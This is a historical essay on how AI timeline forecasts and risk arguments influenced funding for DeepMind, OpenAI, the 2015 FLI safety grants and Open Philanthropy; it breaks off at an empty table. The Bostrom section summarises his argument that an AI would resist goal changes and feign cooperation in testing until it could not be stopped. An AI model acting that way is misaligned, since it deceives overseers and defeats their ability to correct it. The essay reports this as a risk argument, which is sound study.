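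It is unclear how much Kurzweil influenced the founding of the Singularity Institute. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had been in print for about a year and a half, so it could have had an influence. But "singularity" was Vinge's term, and Kurzweil did not use it in a title until 2005, when the institute was five years old. Yudkowsky later rejected the method behind Kurzweil's dates. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He still accepted the larger story that machines would surpass people and that this could go very badly.

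The institute depended on a few rich donors. *Timeline of AI safety* names PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as key funders of AI safety before 2013, when the field had close ties to transhumanism, the movement to extend human abilities and lifespans through technology. Thiel appears to have stopped giving to the field after 2015.

Legg also had links to the institute, having won a $10,000 prize in its name for his research, but he disagreed with it about how much safety work could be done before AGI existed. An interviewer asked him in about 2011 whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI. Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work. He therefore expected purely abstract safety analysis to be "very shaky". Like the institute, he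 took the danger seriously, and in the same interview he called AI his number one risk for the century.

### From the Singularity Summit to DeepMind

From 2006 to 2012 the institute held the Singularity Summit, a conference series that Thiel funded. Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer who had met Legg at University College London, spoke there in August 2010. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Thiel. In his talk, Hassabis proposed building AGI by borrowing the brain's general methods of processing information. His opening slide carried the name DeepMind, which nobody had yet used in public.

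Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess and had prepared a remark about it. He told Thiel that the best players understood the distinct strengths of the bishop and the knight, which have the same nominal value. Thiel agreed to meet Hassabis, Legg and their co-founder Mustafa Suleyman the next day, and later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider, citing a New York Times report. Hodson gives Thiel's share as £1.4 million of the £2 million raised, about the same amount at the exchange rates of the time. Hassabis formally founded DeepMind on 15 November 2010.

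When Google bought DeepMind for about $600 million in January 2014, Thiel's Founders Fund held 27% of DeepMind's shares and Hassabis held 21%, according to British company records examined in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. Tallinn's fund missed the first funding round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1%.

The Summit is the clearest case in this period of a timeline narrative affecting funding, because the conference existed to discuss the singularity and Hassabis went there to find an investor who cared about it. But Thiel had his own reasons. At the 2009 Summit, he had said his greatest fear was that the singularity would take too long, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. He was supporting an institute that had turned to AI's dangers while worrying that AI would come too slowly, and the singularity narrative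 helped him justify funding both the institute and DeepMind.

Kurzweil's dates are also a poor explanation for Hassabis's own ambition. Charles Matthews, who taught him the board game Go at Cambridge, told Hodson that Hassabis was already planning at the age of 20 what he needed to do before he could enter AI. That was in 1996 or 1997, before *The Age of Spiritual Machines* appeared. In the summer of 1997, Hassabis told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player. He could have read an earlier book by Moravec or Kurzweil, but Hodson's account supports games and his interest in his own learning as the influences.

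DeepMind gave people who expected AGI a place to work, but Legg told Patel that hiring for AGI safety was very hard in the early years. The first safety recruit, in about 2013, had already published on the subject but agreed to work only part-time because he feared that giving up his other research would damage his career. Legg thinks DeepMind's open discussion of safety later gave the subject some credibility. He also thinks the company sped up AI, though perhaps only a little, since other groups would probably have made many of the same advances before long. He said both effects are hard to judge because nobody knows what would have happened without the company.

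### Who the founders' stories leave out

All this evidence comes from a few founders and the people around them. No survey asked the far larger group who entered machine learning in these years whether Kurzweil or Vinge had influenced them. Many had other motives, such as an interest in statistics, the brain or a well-paid job in software. Even people who worked on AGI came to it in different ways. Legg suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" for a book Ben Goertzel was planning, and Goertzel told Shapira that he first came across the idea of smart machines in science fiction, including the original *Star Trek*.

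Some accounts also describe Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, as a reader of Kurzweil. Legg says he has known Amodei since about 2005 and that the two have talked on and off about AGI safety. Amodei could have picked up the same ideas from those conversations without reading Kurzweil's book.

The record may also understate Kurzweil's influence, because anyone who had entered the field because of him had a reason not to say so. Legg wrote in the comments on his 2009 post that most AGI researchers he knew left the term out of their papers because they feared academic colleagues would call them cranks.

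### Did forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths?

If forecasts of AI were mainly wishful thinking, forecasters might choose dates early enough for the technology to save them. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, called this the Maes-Garreau law. The AI researcher Pattie Maes had reportedly collected predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers, and found that the dates matched each forecaster's seventieth birthday. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept the data.

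Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on a database of 257 AI predictions compiled by Singularity Institute researchers, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 of these. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, predicted AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the law failed. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI. Many forecasters may still expect to live to see AI, but they do not tend to predict that it will arrive just before they die.

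The data better fitted another suspicion, that forecasters always put AI about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala reported that 34% of expert forecasts and 39% of non-expert forecasts put it 16 to 25 years ahead, and that past failed forecasts showed a similar pattern. A forecaster who chooses such a date can claim to be working on something important with little risk of being proved wrong before retirement. When Armstrong presented the results at a Singularity Institute event, he told the audience to spread their error bars.

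However, Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was wrong. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that they had mistaken a spreadsheet column recording how people reached their predictions for one recording who was an expert, so Kurzweil and Moravec appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the forecasts again. Among AGI researchers, 54% put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of other AI researchers and 47% of futurists.

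That difference could mean that people who already expected AGI within their careers chose to work on it, or that people adopted the forecast after joining others who held it. It could also be partly chance, since Armstrong described the data as "incredibly sparse".

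## Bostrom's Superintelligence and the first large safety grants

In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a bestseller about machines far more capable than people. Kurzweil had based his argument on a predicted date, but Bostrom wrote in the preface that his case did not depend on AI being close to a breakthrough. The book's reception therefore helps distinguish the influence of forecasting that AI will arrive soon from the influence of arguing that it will be dangerous whenever it arrives.

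### The argument and its dates

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. He asked how quickly a machine might go from roughly human ability to that level, and treated the rate of improvement as the skilled effort that goes into improving the system divided by how hard the system is to improve. While people do all the work, that effort grows slowly. Once the machine does most of the work on itself, each gain in ability increases the effort available for the next one. Progress then speeds up unless the remaining problems get harder at least as fast. Bostrom thought the transition would probably take much less than decades, which might give one project a decisive lead over the rest of the world.

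He also argued that a system could be highly intelligent and still pursue almost any aim, even one as pointless as making paperclips. Whatever its aim, it would have reason to acquire resources, keep itself running and stop people from changing its goals. Good behaviour during testing would be weak evidence of safety, because a system that intended to defy its makers would do best to cooperate until they could no longer stop it. Bostrom concluded that people need to know how to control a superintelligence before they build the first one.

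None of these steps includes a year. For dates, Bostrom relied on surveys that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller had carried out. They asked four groups of specialists when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The combined median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Among the 29 respondents from a group of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, the median year for a 50% chance was 2050. Bostrom thought the respondents gave too little probability to late dates. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), a World Economic Forum article on the book and the survey, said that AI scientists strongly expected such machines this century but found it very difficult to predict when.

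Müller and Bostrom asked each survey respondent to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Respondents gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 18%, and the most-cited researchers gave it 8%. Some journalists misreported this result. Naked Security's *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an 'existential threat'*, for example, reported the 18% average as the share of experts who held that belief.

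### Two influential readers

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in early August 2014 and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The warning was repeated more widely than the recommendation; Android Authority's *$7 million in grants awarded to projects* (2015), for example, quotes the warning without mentioning Bostrom.

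The tweet shows that Musk valued the book, but not that the book changed his mind. In June, before publication, he had told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind partly to keep an eye on a potentially dangerous technology. His dates were also much earlier than Bostrom's. In a comment that appeared briefly on the website Edge in November 2014, he wrote that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. He added that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast the field was moving. He thus attributed his near date to what he had seen as an investor. He was far more confident than the researchers in the survey, which fits MacKenzie's idea that people one step away from the work are the most certain.

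In a February 2015 blog post, Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject. He gave no date for its arrival, but he objected to people who accepted the danger and dismissed it as certainly far off, which he called "sloppy, dangerous thinking".

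Before the book appeared, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two other scientists warned in The Independent on 1 May 2014 against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. According to a University of Nottingham blog, the Hollywood film *Transcendence* prompted their warning.

### From Puerto Rico to the $10 million gift

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new organisation led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, held a meeting on AI's future in Puerto Rico. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people took part and Jaan Tallinn, an FLI co-founder, paid for the whole event. An open letter followed that called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" but gave no date for human-level AI. By the end of the year it had over 8,600 signatures, and the early signatories included DeepMind's founders and research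 leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft.

Musk then promised $10 million for research. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, adding that he was giving the money because he agreed with them. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* also attributes his decision to the breadth of agreement. This is unusually direct evidence of a donor's reasons, and Musk mentioned neither Bostrom nor a deadline. But a donor announcing a gift has reason to cite respected researchers, and Musk's private fears about the next five to ten years may have mattered more than he said publicly.

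The book may have contributed earlier, by making the meeting easier to organise and the letter easier to sign. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* links the growth of Bostrom's institute to *Superintelligence*, which it says both Musk and Bill Gates endorsed. This evidence rests on timing and comes from a university with an interest in promoting its own author.

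Open Philanthropy, then closely tied to the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000. Its written explanation, *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), describes human-level AI as plausible "sometime this century", which is too vague to justify hurrying. The document emphasizes the chance to help start a field, since this was the first call for proposals aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety. Tegmark went further in an interview quoted by Carrier Management (2015), claiming that all earlier investment had gone into making AI systems more intelligent. But Thiel and Tallinn had been paying for safety work for years, though mostly outside universities.

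Musk had capped his contribution to this round at $6 million, spread evenly over three years, so Open Philanthropy's staff thought it very unlikely that FLI could have funded the extra proposals without their grant. But they thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere.

### What the 37 grants paid for

About 300 researchers and groups applied for a total of $105 million. On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced 37 grants. FLI usually gave their total as about $7 million, but its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million, and the amounts in the annual report add up to $6.7 million. On any of these figures, the grants covered about 6% or 7% of the money requested.

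The grants fall into roughly six groups, though several projects could belong to more than one.

| Subject | Grants | Total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, secure and explainable systems | 9 | $1.56 million | Manuela Veloso, robots that explain their decisions |
| Human preferences, values and oversight | 8 | $1.41 million | Stuart Russell, AI that learns what people want |
| Control, forecasting and strategy for human-level AI and beyond | 9 | $0.93 million | Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, systems that don't resist correction |
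| Economics, law, weapons and research ethics | 6 | $0.86 million | Heather Roff, human control of autonomous weapons |
| Research centre | 1 | $1.5 million | Nick Bostrom, AI strategy and policy |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45 million | Wendell Wallach, workshops on responsible development |

Bostrom received the largest grant, for a joint centre at Oxford and Cambridge. In the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, he said the centre would concentrate on AI's long-term impacts and on systems that exceed human abilities in most domains. The centre and the nine projects on human-level AI and beyond account for a little over a third of the money. Much of the rest went to problems that would exist even if machines never matched human abilities. For instance, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University planned algorithms that detect unfamiliar situations and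 then ask a person for help.

Few recipients' projects depended on when human-level AI would arrive, and those who mentioned a date disagreed. Bart Selman of Cornell wrote of a general consensus that human-level AI would arrive within one or two decades, though his technical abstract limited the claim to a range of cognitive tasks. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Centre for Effective Altruism thought that people would probably not have to deal with superintelligent systems for many years. His $119,670 project was to model how the expected date should change what funders support. Direct work on safety looked better if human-level AI was near, while theory and training more researchers looked better if it was distant. The project most directly concerned with dates, AI Impacts, received $49,310, less than 1% of the total. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and a smaller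 grant from Bostrom's institute would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

Twenty-nine of the 37 lead recipients were at universities, seven were at non-profit organisations and one was at a Swiss AI laboratory. Paul Christiano, Michael Webb and Jacob Steinhardt were still graduate students, but about a dozen recipients were senior computer scientists. Dietterich was president of the main American AI society, Veloso was a past president, and Francesca Rossi led the main international AI conference organisation. The programme gave academics who had spent their careers on other problems a reason to describe their work as safety research. It is unclear how many would have done similar research anyway, since verification, security and explanation were already respectable subjects.

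*Timeline of AI safety* describes a shift in emphasis in 2014 from forecasting towards technical work. The 2015 grants continued that shift but missed much of deep learning, the method behind most of the rapid progress of the time. Open Philanthropy's staff, advised by Dario Amodei, suspected that small budgets had put off leading groups. Reviewers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong applicants withdrew.

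### OpenAI and the fear of coming second

While FLI was choosing its grants, Altman was planning a laboratory. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that he thought people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI. "If it's going to happen anyway," he wrote, someone other than Google, which had owned DeepMind since the previous year, should do it first. The email, the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit.

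Altman's argument depends on the claims that nobody can prevent AGI, that the first developer will gain unusual power, and that Google is a worse choice than the people making the argument, but not on any date for AGI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had discussed how competing projects might neglect safety to win a race, and a reader could have used this to argue against founding another competitor. When Altman and Musk founded one, they also made it more likely that nobody could prevent AGI, because a second well-funded laboratory would now continue if DeepMind slowed down.

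DeepMind comes up often in their later messages, which Field collected in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. In November 2015 Musk proposed the name "Freemind", to contrast with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He said he was ready to take time from his other companies because AI might be "the biggest near-term existential threat". A year after OpenAI was founded, he complained that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake because it reduced the sense of urgency.

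The same emails show other motives. In June 2015 Altman wanted to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as a "first-class requirement". He proposed requiring a small board's approval to release anything dangerous. He also wanted to give the researchers a large financial upside through shares in Y Combinator's companies. Musk wanted to influence the direction of anything he funded, and by 2017 he was demanding initial control of a for-profit successor. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who had helped found OpenAI, agreed with Musk that Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", but told him that the structure he proposed could let Musk create one too.

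When Altman wrote his early emails to Musk, Musk was a possible donor who already distrusted Google, so Altman had reason to stress the argument Musk would like best. The parties to a bitter lawsuit also influenced which messages became public. Musk is seeking more than $130 billion in the case, which went to trial in April 2026, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Musk vs. Altman*.

Neither man seems to have based his argument on a predicted year in the founding exchanges, and OpenAI wrote in its public announcement of December 2015 that it was "hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach". The closest Musk came to a forecast was "near-term". That word still mattered, because a threat generations away would hardly have justified neglecting SpaceX.

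The founders hoped their purpose would also attract staff. Musk wrote that the "whole point" of the announcement was to recruit top talent, and in his draft he admitted that the pay was low but defended the goal. But on the eve of the launch Altman expected DeepMind to make "massive counteroffers", and he asked Musk about raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, according to The Verge (2024). Musk also pressed for a public commitment of $1 billion instead of $100 million. As a non-profit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, by its own figures in Fortune (2024). Open Philanthropy joined the donors in 2017.

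Bostrom had doubts about OpenAI's plan to share its work widely. In a paper on openness in AI development, he argued that publishing methods could make the race between developers closer and leave the leader less time to pause for safety. Musk and Altman had accepted his warning about superintelligence but not his view of how to respond.

### Wait But Why and the new experts

Many people met Bostrom's argument through Tim Urban's two-part essay on the blog Wait But Why, published in January 2015. Urban combined Bostrom's fears with Kurzweil's curves of accelerating progress and illustrated them with cartoons. The second part tells the story of Turry, a machine built to write greeting cards by hand, which kills everyone so that it can write more of them. Urban also made the dates more definite. He took the survey's median of 2040 for human-level AI, added 20 years for the step to superintelligence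 and presented 2060 as the central expert view. Readers who changed their plans after the essay could therefore have been responding to the story of Turry or to a date that plays little part in the book's argument.

Famous commentators reached an even larger audience. The study *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020) used Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 to trace how people came to associate AI with risk. The risk was mostly existential, and the association became popular after the last quarter of 2014, months after *Superintelligence* came out. No AI disaster had occurred, so the association came from public statements by people whom the study calls experts.

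*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) is a chronology of warnings about AI by prestigious scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs between 2014 and 2018, and examines whether they were experts in AI. Galanos accepts their expertise in other fields but questions their knowledge of AI. In a later lecture, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, he names Hawking and Musk as people with little or no experience of programming AI who influenced policy debate. He also explained in a 2019 talk, *AI hype and experts*, that he regards Bostrom's data as suspect where expertise is concerned. Two of the four groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, and were probably more interested in human-level machines than most AI researchers were.

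The criticism fits the press coverage better than it fits the grants. Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, had joined Hawking in the 2014 warning, and AI researchers reviewed the FLI proposals. But Galanos's account helps explain how authority passed from one group to another. Researchers signed a mild letter in favour of beneficial AI, Musk cited their signatures when he gave $10 million, and reporters covered the grants under headlines about saving the world from evil machines. A researcher who had signed only to support more reliable software could appear to endorse a claim about extinction.

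### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known reply in March 2015. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought killer robots might appear in the far future, but he saw no productive way to work on the problem yet. He also thought talk of killer robots distracted people from the effect of automation on jobs. A few months earlier, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that malevolent AI was not worth worrying about for the next few hundred years.

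Russell answered that Ng had chosen the wrong comparison. Companies were already spending heavily to create human-level AI, he argued, which was more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. The work on air would have to be done before departure, even if departure were decades away. Russell's comparison assumes that researchers can do useful work in advance, which Shane Legg had doubted. Many of the 2015 grants avoided that difficulty by funding work on existing kinds of AI, in the hope that the results would apply to later ones.

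In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never, and Etzioni concluded that the experts did not see a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom had never claimed superintelligence was imminent, and that Etzioni had asked about timing but not danger. More than 25 years meant after 2041, which was compatible with Bostrom's own surveys. Most of Etzioni's respondents could therefore have accepted the dates in *Superintelligence* and still disagreed with Bostrom about whether to start work on safety.

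## Open Philanthropy's timeline estimates and its grants

When Open Philanthropy helped pay for the 2015 safety grants, it described human-level AI only as plausible sometime this century. In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, published an estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years and used it to argue for making AI a top priority. Open Philanthropy, which has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025, became the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Because it publishes both its forecasts and its grants, outsiders can check whether its spending changed when its expectations did.

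### At least 10% within 20 years

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that leads to a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition is broader than AGI, because a system that did scientists' work in a few crucial fields might qualify even if it lacked many other human abilities. The broader definition makes an early date easier to believe.

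Karnofsky considered surveys of researchers, trends in computer hardware and the opinions of his technical advisers. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the most-cited researchers gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean). But he suspected most respondents had answered without much thought, and he thought hardware trends were a poor guide to what AI would be able to do. He relied more on Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three machine learning researchers whom he described as close friends and relatively junior. With three others, they drew up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do but machines could not. The list did not look especially long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Together, the researchers' estimates suggested a probability of 10% or more.

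He also considered the objection that AI researchers had been wrong before, but Muehlhauser's study of past forecasts persuaded him that they had been fairly cautious since the 1970s. That record was narrow, though, as Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one collection came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

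Karnofsky wrote that without his timeline estimate, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority. This is unusually good evidence that a forecast influenced a funder, because he explained what Open Philanthropy would have done if he had expected AI later. But he based the estimate largely on private conversations and did not expect his account of them to convince sceptics.

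In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argued that even a 20-year timeline is urgent for a philanthropist, because new fields and institutions take a long time to grow. He had once thought that early safety research would be useless, since AI methods would have changed completely by the time it mattered. The possibility of advanced AI within 20 years weakened that objection, and further conversations persuaded him that some technical problems were worth studying regardless of when advanced AI arrived.

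Karnofsky also argued from expected value. If a cause has only a 10% chance of mattering within 20 years, a funder might discount it by 90%, but its expected value is still higher if the stakes are more than ten times those of the alternatives. He thought the stakes were large enough to more than make up for the discount. On this reasoning, the exact date matters less than whether an early date is a serious possibility.

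The estimate first affected how senior staff spent their time. Karnofsky planned to commit more to AI in 2016 than to any other focus area, but mostly in staff time, which was scarcer than money. He also worried that publicity about AI risk could lead to premature regulation, and thought such publicity had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage.

### The OpenAI and Georgetown grants

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid over three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, and he and another board member would oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this larger proposal. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, including better relations with leading researchers and some influence over OpenAI's approach to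 safety.

Open Philanthropy justified the size of the grant partly by the possibility that transformative AI would arrive early. It argued that if this happened within 20 years, AI safety would matter more than its other causes, and OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. A funder could accept this argument while thinking an early date unlikely, because the grant would do the most good if AI did arrive early.

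The people behind the forecast had ties to the grantee. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisors, Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei had helped produce the 2016 estimate. The forecast and the choice of grantee were therefore not independent judgements, though this does not show that the estimate was biased or the grant mistaken.

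The grant soon attracted criticism. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI mainly gained an endorsement as a safety organisation, because the money was too small to matter to it. The money probably did matter, since $30 million was about a fifth of the roughly $135 million that OpenAI, by its own later figures, raised as a non-profit.

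In January 2019 Open Philanthropy made a larger commitment, $55 million over five years, to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Jason Matheny, who had directed the US intelligence community's research agency, was to lead it. Muehlhauser, whose study had informed the 2016 estimate, investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* cites the 2016 case for AI work but gives no probability or year for transformative AI. Open Philanthropy expected demands for government action to become more frequent if AI kept progressing quickly, and thought officials were too focused on staying technologically ahead of rivals. It also wanted officials to have good advice on accidents and arms races.

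They also feared that the grant might be premature, because it is hard to give useful advice about risks that are still speculative, and a prominent think tank might encourage harmful early regulation. Even so, Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, which brought its commitment to about $102 million. A new policy institute needs years to earn officials' trust, and Karnofsky had thought philanthropy was suited to such slow investments.

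### Cotra's biological anchors

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report of more than 200 pages on when transformative AI might arrive. She asked when a developer could afford to train a sufficiently capable model, whereas Kurzweil had asked when an affordable computer would match the brain's speed. She also used a range of estimates rather than one.

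She first estimated how many arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Training GPT-3, that year's most advanced language model, had taken about 10²³. She based her estimate on six comparisons with biology, the "biological anchors", and gave each a weight. The figures below come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, which wrote a guide to the report.

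| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Typical FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's power, and feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's power, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
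| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six figures were much too low. The "horizon" is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A model learning to finish a sentence gets that feedback almost at once, but one learning to run a research project may not get it for months. Longer horizons require much more computation for each data point, and Cotra was most uncertain about which horizon was right.

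Next she estimated how much computation a developer could afford each year. She assumed that its price would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount required every two to three years. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the richest country's GDP.

In Cotra's model, the probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of her estimates that a developer could afford by that year. This came to about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median year was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and too low for late dates, because researchers might find other routes to transformative AI.

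In August 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI to about 2040. She gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The most important reason for the change was that she now thought a less capable model might be enough. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can. Two years later she thought a model that automated most of AI research might suffice, because it could speed up the work needed to automate everything else. Such a model might also need only short-horizon training, since much of AI research involves writing code that a computer can test quickly.

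Readers noticed that Cotra's new numbers implied a nearly 4% chance of transformative AI per year between 2036 and 2040, but only 1% per year in the following decade. She replied that developers could not keep increasing spending so quickly forever, so progress would probably slow if the boom had not produced transformative AI by then. She had also warned that her numbers were volatile.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes the late median mainly to an underestimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had predicted investment in data centres and the falling price of computation fairly well, but she had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the rate turned out to be about 200%. She had relied largely on one study of image recognition, where researchers had already found many of the easy improvements,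 and had said that she had studied this part of the model least.

Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this made effective computation grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Going from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor requires a 300-billion-fold increase, which would take about 21 years at the lower rate and 11 at the higher one if growth never slowed. The retrospective also reports that correcting the growth rates in a later model by Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson moved its median from 2043 to 2030.

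### Did the late median guide the grants?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks Cotra's model did real damage. In December 2025 he argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy's long timelines and low estimates of catastrophe had controlled its funding, and asked for evidence against this view. He recalled staff telling him that Cotra's report represented the organisation's thinking, and that his institute should address the report's premises if it wanted money. In his view, a 10% chance of AI by 2036 did not excuse the late median, which encouraged people to treat an emergency as a remote possibility.

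Part of his complaint was that effective altruists at Oxford expected AGI only in the distant future. In 2017 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute there, had asked colleagues to draw their probability distributions for when AGI would arrive, without seeing each other's answers. The eight median years were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Bostrom did not take part. The exercise is evidence against the complaint about Oxford, but Ord's colleagues did not control Open Philanthropy's budget.

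In a LessWrong reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one commenter wrote that many of Open Philanthropy's staff had expected AI in less than 30 years and thought they could do more good if it came early. The commenter said that most of the money for AI safety had therefore gone to work aimed at earlier dates and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. Both accounts are recollections, but the published reasons for the OpenAI grant support the commenter's. In 2017 Open Philanthropy explicitly gave extra weight to the chance that AI would come early.

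The published forecasts may also have been later than some private ones. Another commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy, who took short timelines seriously but did not want others to repeat this. They feared outsiders would conclude that AI was important to build without accepting that it was dangerous. If the commenter remembers correctly, people close to the funder kept a forecast private because they expected that spreading it would help make it come true.

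### Paying people to change the forecast

In 2022 and 2023, two funders offered money for better estimates. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its probability estimates about AI and offered prizes for arguments that changed them by a large enough amount. This gave critics a reason to challenge the estimates behind the fund's decisions. But FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, while the competition was still open, and the fund closed.

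Open Philanthropy held a contest in 2023 for essays that might change its views on the timing and danger of AGI. Yudkowsky complained that all the prize money went to entrants who argued for later dates or lower risk, whereas the organisation's staff later moved in the opposite direction. He considered this predictable, because an institution can look open-minded by rewarding criticism that doesn't ask it to become more extreme. The judges may instead have found those essays the best argued. They had to choose winners years before anyone could know which forecasts were right.

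Outside forecasters might not have corrected the error either. According to a reply to Yudkowsky, Cotra's 2020 report predicted that developers would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. In 2022 a group of "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, predicted a maximum of $35 million by 2024 and only $300 million by 2050. A funder that relied on this forecast would have been further from the truth than one that used Cotra's.

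### From $168 million to over $1 billion

The largest increase in spending came after 2024. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and field-building. The organisation expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

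Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives lower totals for the same years, $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025, but these cover only the technical AI safety team. An outside count of the public grants in two of its funds came to about $400 million for 2025, more than Coefficient's own total.

| What the total covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
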